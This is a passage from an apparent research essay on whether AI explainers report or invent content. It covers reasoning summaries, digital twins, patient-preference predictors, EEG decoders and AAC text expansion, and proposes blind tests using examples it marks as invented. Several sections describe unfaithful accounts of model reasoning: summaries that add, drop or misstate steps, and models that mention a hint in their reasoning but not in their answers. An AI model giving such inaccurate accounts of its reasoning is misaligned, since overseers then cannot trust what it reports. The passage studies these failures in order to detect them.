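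Very few studies compare summaries with full reasoning. The most direct comparison is in an appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a security flaw. The comparison covers only 18 chains of thought from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on competition maths problems. Panfilov and colleagues couldn't confirm that their copies of the reasoning were exact, though they used only copies within 5% of the length the provider reported.

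They found several kinds of distortion:

- In one case, Claude half-remembered a value, wrote it with a question mark and then calculated a different one. The summary stated the remembered value as a fact, two sentences before giving the calculated one.
- In another, Claude stated the answer and wrote "Let me verify by computing". The summary had "Let me set up coordinates" instead, so a reader could mistake a check for the way Claude found the answer.
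- One summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no mathematics. It covered only the last part of the reasoning, which was about how to present the answer.

Most of these are omissions, but the third summary also seems to add the opinion that a step-by-step approach is "a great way to clarify things". The corresponding part of the reasoning mentions only that the user wants the steps, so the opinion probably came from the summarizer. Panfilov and colleagues didn't count how often summaries add content, and 33 examples from one kind of problem would be too few for a reliable rate.

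The comparison also shows why an accurate summary isn't enough. In 9 of the 18 Claude cases, the reasoning gave the answer before deriving it. The model may have remembered the answer from training. If so, a summary could reproduce every line of the derivation without revealing where the answer came from.

With open models, researchers can see the whole chain of thought, but studies of summaries there have mostly had a different aim. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) replaces a model's earlier reasoning with a short summary every 2,048 tokens and trains the summarizer to help the model continue. After training, 90% of the summaries stated which problems the model had finished, compared with 52% before. But a summarizer could also help the model by correcting a mistake or solving the next step without saying so, which would make the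 summary a less accurate account of the earlier reasoning.

*MEMENTO* (2026), evidently to guard against this risk, forbids its summarizer to invent facts, repair mistakes or solve the problem again. *GenMem* (2026), which summarizes the work of agents, tells its summarizer to mark a run that contains only a final answer as weak evidence "instead of pretending a procedure was observed". These instructions are sensible, but the students in Wegner and colleagues' experiments were also told not to use what they knew, so only a test can show whether a summarizer follows its instructions.

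### A proposed blind test for summarizers

A summarizer's claims are easier to check than an activation verbaliser's because the source is text. But a summarizer can guess the usual solution to a problem instead of reporting the written reasoning, so researchers need the same kind of controls as for verbalisers. No published study seems to have used such controls on reasoning summaries, so the following is a proposal with an invented example.

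An open model is asked how many square tiles with 30 cm sides will cover a 4.5 m by 3 m floor. The answer is 150. Researchers make two copies of its chain of thought and add a different false start to each. In copy A, the model misreads 4.5 as 5.4, gets 180 and corrects itself. In copy B, it adds 10% for breakages, gets 165 and then removes the spares because they weren't requested. Both copies end with 150, and nothing in the question suggests either false start.

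The researchers then vary what the summarizer receives along with the question and the answer:

| Reasoning supplied | Summary if reporting | Summary if authoring |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Mentions the misreading | The usual solution |
| Copy B | Mentions the allowance for breakages | The usual solution |
| A copy without the conversion from centimetres to metres | Doesn't mention a conversion | Says that the model converted the units |
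| Reasoning about a different problem, such as train times | Describes the trains or points out the mismatch | A calculation about tiles |
| None | Says that there is no reasoning to summarize | The usual solution |

The summaries written without access to any reasoning are the baseline for which steps a summarizer tends to add by itself. If a step appears in the baseline and in a summary of copy A, but not in copy A, the summarizer probably authored it.

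Swapping in reasoning about trains creates the sharpest conflict, but a summarizer might notice such an obvious mismatch and become unusually careful. Copies A and B avoid this because both fit the question. The test could also hide the question and answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) does something similar when it tests whether models can read one another's reasoning. It gives them an unfinished chain of thought without the problem and has them predict the final answer.

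A short summary can't include everything, so leaving out the misreading isn't necessarily a failure. Researchers would ask the summarizer, in a separate run, whether the reasoning contains a mistake that the model corrected. If the summarizer can describe the mistake when asked, it processed the passage but left the mistake out of the summary. The unit conversion missing from the reasoning is a better test of authoring, because the need to be brief can't explain why a summary would add a step.

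Added steps may make the reasoning unnatural. Researchers could instead collect real chains of thought and choose steps that never appear in the baseline summaries. Such steps would be harder to find, but the results would better reflect ordinary use. A more serious limitation is that outsiders can't choose what text a provider's summarizer receives. They could test their own summarizers on open models, but only the providers, which have both the reasoning and the summaries, could run the full test on the summaries that users see.

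Researchers could combine this test with the hint test using Young's public records. In a rough keyword search, the open models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their chains of thought but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a provider hid the reasoning of a model like that, users could learn about the hint only from the summary. Summarizing the reasoning from the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer would show how often summaries keep the model's mention of the hint.

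## Accounts of what a user wants but has not said

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes assumed without basis that a user had a particular native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such cases: the Russian reply to an English prompt, and four others in which Claude switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They counted how often the NLA's accounts mentioned each language. The language of the coming reply came up repeatedly, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that just tended to mention foreign languages would not have produced this pattern.

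In the Russian case, the accounts referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Because the idea persisted on so little evidence, the researchers suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. The original writers in those examples had used another language, so a model that learned to guess the language from slight clues would have predicted the replies better. The same habit led the model to attribute a native language to ordinary users on almost no evidence.

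The NLA's account of Claude and Claude's account of the user can be right or wrong independently. If the NLA described Claude correctly, the NLA was reporting, while Claude was authoring a trait it attributed to the user. The user can easily see the mistake when Claude replies in Russian, but might not notice if a wrong guess about their income or politics changed an answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 paper on ChatGPT and inferred political orientation, cites research in which models inferred users' backgrounds from small details in their prompts and then relied on stereotypes of race, age, gender and income.

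### Asking the person

Researchers can ask a user whether an account of what they want is right, but agreement alone doesn't show that they wanted it before reading the account. Someone who tells an assistant to "find somewhere nice to stay in Lisbon" may not have decided between a quiet street and a lively one. If the assistant replies, "You want somewhere quiet, so that you can rest after the conference," the user may agree because this was already true, because it sounds sensible, or because reading it led them to decide.

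The essay experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe showed that people don't always notice when they have changed their minds. A user who reads the explainer's account and says "yes, that's what I meant" could be making the same mistake. Researchers should therefore ask users what they want and record the answer before they see the account, and keep that answer from the explainer.

Medical researchers already use sealed answers of this kind to study how well relatives and other surrogates know a patient's wishes. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and the surrogates independently predicted their answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025)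 reports that surrogates rarely get more than 68% right, even when they are close relatives.

A sealed answer can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Researchers can allow for this by asking some people the same question twice, some weeks apart. The share of people whose two answers match roughly estimates the best score an explainer could reach.

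### Digital twins with and without a personal history

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that has information about one person and answers new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of over 2,000 Americans, each built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The best version was about 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back.

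Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much of this accuracy came from the personal information. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions with the person's full history, with only 14 demographic facts, or with no information about the person:

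| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. Using the full history, with its hundreds of extra answers, raised accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

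The correlations, which measure whether a twin gives higher answers for people who gave higher answers, are more favourable to the twins. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. A model that has only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. The correlations show that the personal history affected the accounts, so the twins were not purely authoring. The effect was small, since a correlation of 0.2 explains only about 4% of the variation between people.

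On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from the demographic model's answers and by 0.252 from the actual people's. The twins' answers were therefore closer to a stereotype of each person than to the person's own answers. Other models and settings didn't change the results much, and the best correlation was 0.232.

Some of the new questions may have had little connection with the history, in which case even a perfect reader would have failed. The twins could evidently use a history when it was relevant. On the question about lacking control, which the researchers picked as an unusually clear case, the full history raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555.

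*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) includes a positive control for this problem. The researchers showed language models 20 of a person's own decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but this hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82% right, so the decisions contained information that the language models mostly failed to use.

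An earlier experiment with interviews had better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a national survey of social attitudes, compared with 0.74 for twins built from demographics alone, where 1 means matching people as well as they match themselves. Peng and colleagues point out that the interviews lasted two hours and that nobody outside the project can check how much they overlapped with the survey questions. A twin that repeats what the person said in an interview is reporting, but it hasn't worked out anything the person left unsaid.

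Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them, or better than guesses based on how people generally score, and longer extracts did not reliably help. In a control, the models received the person's actual personality scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 turned these into matching answers fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so filling in the questionnaire was not its main difficulty.

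### Stereotypes and other people's histories

An explainer can be right about many users by describing the group they belong to. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models predict 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. GPT-5.1's predictions had an average correlation of 0.58 with a person's own answers when it had no information about that person, and 0.61 when it had a profile listing age, education, occupation and similar facts.

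Zhong and colleagues then measured whether each set of predictions was closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. This was true for 55% to 83% of people with five of the models, compared with about half when another group member's answers replaced the model's predictions. The models' rates fell when the researchers shuffled people between groups.

When a model has only a demographic profile, the group's typical answer is a sensible prediction. The result is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a criticism of the model, since it shows how well an explainer can do without information about the individual.

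The researchers also replaced the profiles with conversations. GPT-5.1's predictions were then closer to the group for only 32% of people, down from 81%, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that conversations preserve more individuality. But the correlation with people's own answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, so the predictions had moved away from the group without getting closer to the person. Language models had written these conversations from the demographic profiles, so they probably contained little individual information. A smaller check with 80 real conversations found less pull towards the group in three of four models.

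An explainer should beat predictions made from someone else's history, as well as those made from demographics. A long history might improve predictions merely by showing what people on a certain website tend to like, and swapping in another person's history tests for this. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) made this swap in *PRIME* with 41 users of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Their system used a person's activity up to 2022 to predict which replies had persuaded that person in 2023 and 2024. The users had marked those replies before the system made any predictions, so the predictions could not have influenced their choices.

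The system did best with the user's own history and worst with a similar user's. The researchers suggest that a similar user's history leads the system to confidently apply the wrong person's preferences, while a very different user's history has little influence. Even with a very different user's history, the system beat a model with no personalization, so part of its advantage must have come from something other than knowing the user.

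### Patients who can no longer answer

An unconscious patient can't say whether an account of their wishes is right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal to fine-tune a language model on a patient's own writings and records and use it to predict which treatment they would have chosen. They accept that nobody can fully verify such a prediction, because the patient may die or may recover with different views. They therefore recommend testing these systems on people who can still answer, by comparing the predictions with their stated choices. They cite a prototype, built with somewhat different methods, that was up to 70.6% accurate.

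*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports a similar figure for GPT-4. They created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53% with five sample choices, barely above chance, and 64% with ten.

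The improvement shows that the predictions depended on the samples, but not that they depended on this particular patient. Any patient's choices would show GPT-4 that people generally prefer to live longer and pay less. Giving it 28 of a different patient's choices would show how much of the 70.5% came from these general preferences.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. People can agree with a system because it predicted their choices or because it persuaded them, so the figure is comparable with the others only if participants answered before they saw the system's suggestions. The makers also want the system to help people think through their values, where some influence may be welcome.

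Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that predicting a patient's choices accurately isn't enough. A model might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. It could then correctly predict that a patient would refuse it, without using anything the patient believed or valued. The patient's family could not tell this from the output, which might even imitate the patient's writing style. When a model fills in values the patient hasn't stated, those values may also vary from one model to another, since *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that language models for clinical use differ in their default values and in how much they respond to what patients say they want.

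Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool that finds relevant statements in the patient's messages and records and shows them word for word, with their date and context. Relatives could then see that the patient had written the words and judge whether they were a joke. Quoting the patient directly would prevent invented statements, but the tool would also sort the statements into those for and against a treatment, which still involves interpretation.

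Marchegiani also argues that a predictive model is unnecessary if the patient has expressed a view and unhelpful if they haven't. The kidney experiment suggests a case in between, where a person's 20 decisions together made the next one fairly predictable, even though none of them contained the answer.

### Brain signals and noise

Some researchers try to use brain signals to work out what a person wants to say. Their decoders usually include a language model, which can write fluent sentences without any signal. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested decoders for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The decoders had to reproduce film reviews and Wikipedia sentences from recordings of people reading them.

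The researchers trained some decoders on EEG and others on random numbers, then tested each kind on both. The table gives the results for a decoder built on the language model BART. The score is BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score with the correct earlier words supplied | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
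| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The higher scores come from teacher forcing, which earlier studies used when reporting their results. At each step, the decoder gets the correct previous words and has to predict only the next one, which a language model can often do without using the brain signal. The correct words aren't available in real use, because nobody knows what the person is trying to say.

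Without teacher forcing, the decoder turned the EEG of someone reading a lukewarm film review into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Many other outputs began with "He was", whatever the person had read.

Training and testing a decoder on noise is a better control than only testing it on noise. A decoder trained on EEG might do badly on noise just because noise is unfamiliar. One trained and tested on noise shows what score is possible with no information from the brain, and here that score was the same as the score with EEG.

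Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models and again found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They then recorded people silently recalling the same sentences up to 16 times over several days. This time, the models had to produce a numerical representation that matched the sentence's meaning, rather than text. The correlations were 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 with noise. However, for all eight models, the noise scores listed for the new recordings are identical to those for the old ones. Separate tests would be very unlikely to match exactly, so the gap between EEG and noise needs an independent check.

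Noise can also carry information by accident. If a burst of noise lasts exactly as long as the recording it replaces, a decoder may recognize the sentence by its length. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) recommends treating above-chance scores on such noise as a sign that the decoder relies on duration. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports a related fault in an earlier decoder. The researchers could reproduce that decoder's results from timing, without any brain data. Removing the shortcut improved decoding, because repeated recordings of a word then gave a better estimate of the brain's response to it.

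Newer systems seem to be improving. In *MEG2text* (2026), Yang and Duan, who also worked on the 2024 noise test, corrected faults in the training and evaluation of a decoder for magnetic brain signals. The correct word was among their system's top ten candidates 64% of the time, about 17 percentage points more often than with the previous best system. Their system also uses a language model to choose words, so this score alone doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the brain signals.

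A decoder can be useful even if it relies on a language model. According to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), all the best implanted speech devices depend heavily on a language model, which in one case cut the typical word error rate by 35 percentage points. If the signal narrows the choice to "wreck a nice beach" and "recognize speech", the language model can help choose between them. The noise test shows whether the signal narrows the choice at all.

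### From a few letters to a sentence

Many people who can't rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak typed text aloud. Typing can be very slow, but language models can speed it up. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes systems that predict the next word, expand the first letters of words into a sentence, or write a full reply from a few keywords, facts about the user and what the other person just said. One word-prediction system allowed up to 30 words per minute.

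Speed affects what a person can take part in. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites a study in which AAC users accepted less control over their words to make humorous comments on time. It also reports that some users and practitioners worry AI could make everyone's messages sound alike and blur the line between a user's own voice and the system's. Similarly, *I, Robot?* (2025) describes some users who would give up a degree of authorship for speed and others who worried about authenticity and about AI changing how they see themselves.

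Unlike facilitated communication, these systems let the user read a suggestion and reject it, but rejecting it takes time and effort. Suppose someone in hospital types "i w t g h". A system that knows the setting might suggest "I want to go home", when the user meant "I want to get help". A tired user might accept a sentence that is only close to what they meant, and a listener would have no way of knowing.

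No published study seems to have run a blind test of these systems with AAC users. Researchers could adapt the screen test from the 1990s. The user sees a picture or short scene that the system has no information about, types a few letters or keywords, and picks from the suggestions. Someone who hasn't seen the picture then tries to identify it from the finished message. To measure what the system adds, the researchers would compare the results with those from the typed input alone, and with those from suggestions the system makes using only the conversation.

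The picture also gives researchers a record of what the user means to say, hidden from the system, without making the user type the message slowly beforehand. In some trials, the conversation should suggest a different picture, such as a cup of tea when the user has seen a broken window. If the message mentions tea, the system supplied that content and the user let it through.

### A sealed-answer test for assistants

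The same controls would work for an assistant that infers what its users want. In an invented example, several hundred people ask for somewhere to stay in Lisbon. Each first records privately whether they want a quiet place, want a lively one, or haven't decided. The assistant then states what the user wants, using different information in different runs. These are the invented results for users who had decided:

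| What the assistant gets along with the request | Matches the sealed answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 55% |
| The user's age, job and country | 61% |
| The history of another user of the same age, job and country | 62% |
| The user's own history | 70% |

Only eight of the 15 points separating the first and last rows come from the user's own history, since the other seven remain when the history belongs to someone else. The assistant's maker might compare just those two rows and credit all 15 to personal knowledge. The researchers should also look separately at swaps between people whose sealed answers differ, because an assistant that reads the history should then describe the other person's wishes.

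To find out whether people adopt the assistant's suggestions, the researchers would show users accounts chosen at random. Of the users who hadn't decided, half would read that they want somewhere quiet and half that they want somewhere lively. Suppose 60% of the first group and 35% of the second later choose a quiet place. The groups were alike before they read the accounts, so the accounts caused the 25-point difference.

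Users who had decided would see either the account written for them or one written for somebody else, and say whether it was right. If 85% accept their own account and 60% accept one written for somebody else, a maker's claim that "85% of users agree with our assistant" is weak evidence that the assistant understands them. This part of the test misleads people, so it suits hotel bookings better than medical decisions, and the researchers should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

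The first question might lead people to form a preference. The researchers can check for this by asking some users only at the end. If these users more often say they have no preference, then asking early created some of the preferences in the sealed answers.

A user who hasn't decided whether they want somewhere quiet has no hidden preference for the assistant to report. For that user, the test should count "you haven't said whether you want somewhere quiet" as correct and "you want somewhere quiet" as authored, even if the user agrees after reading it.
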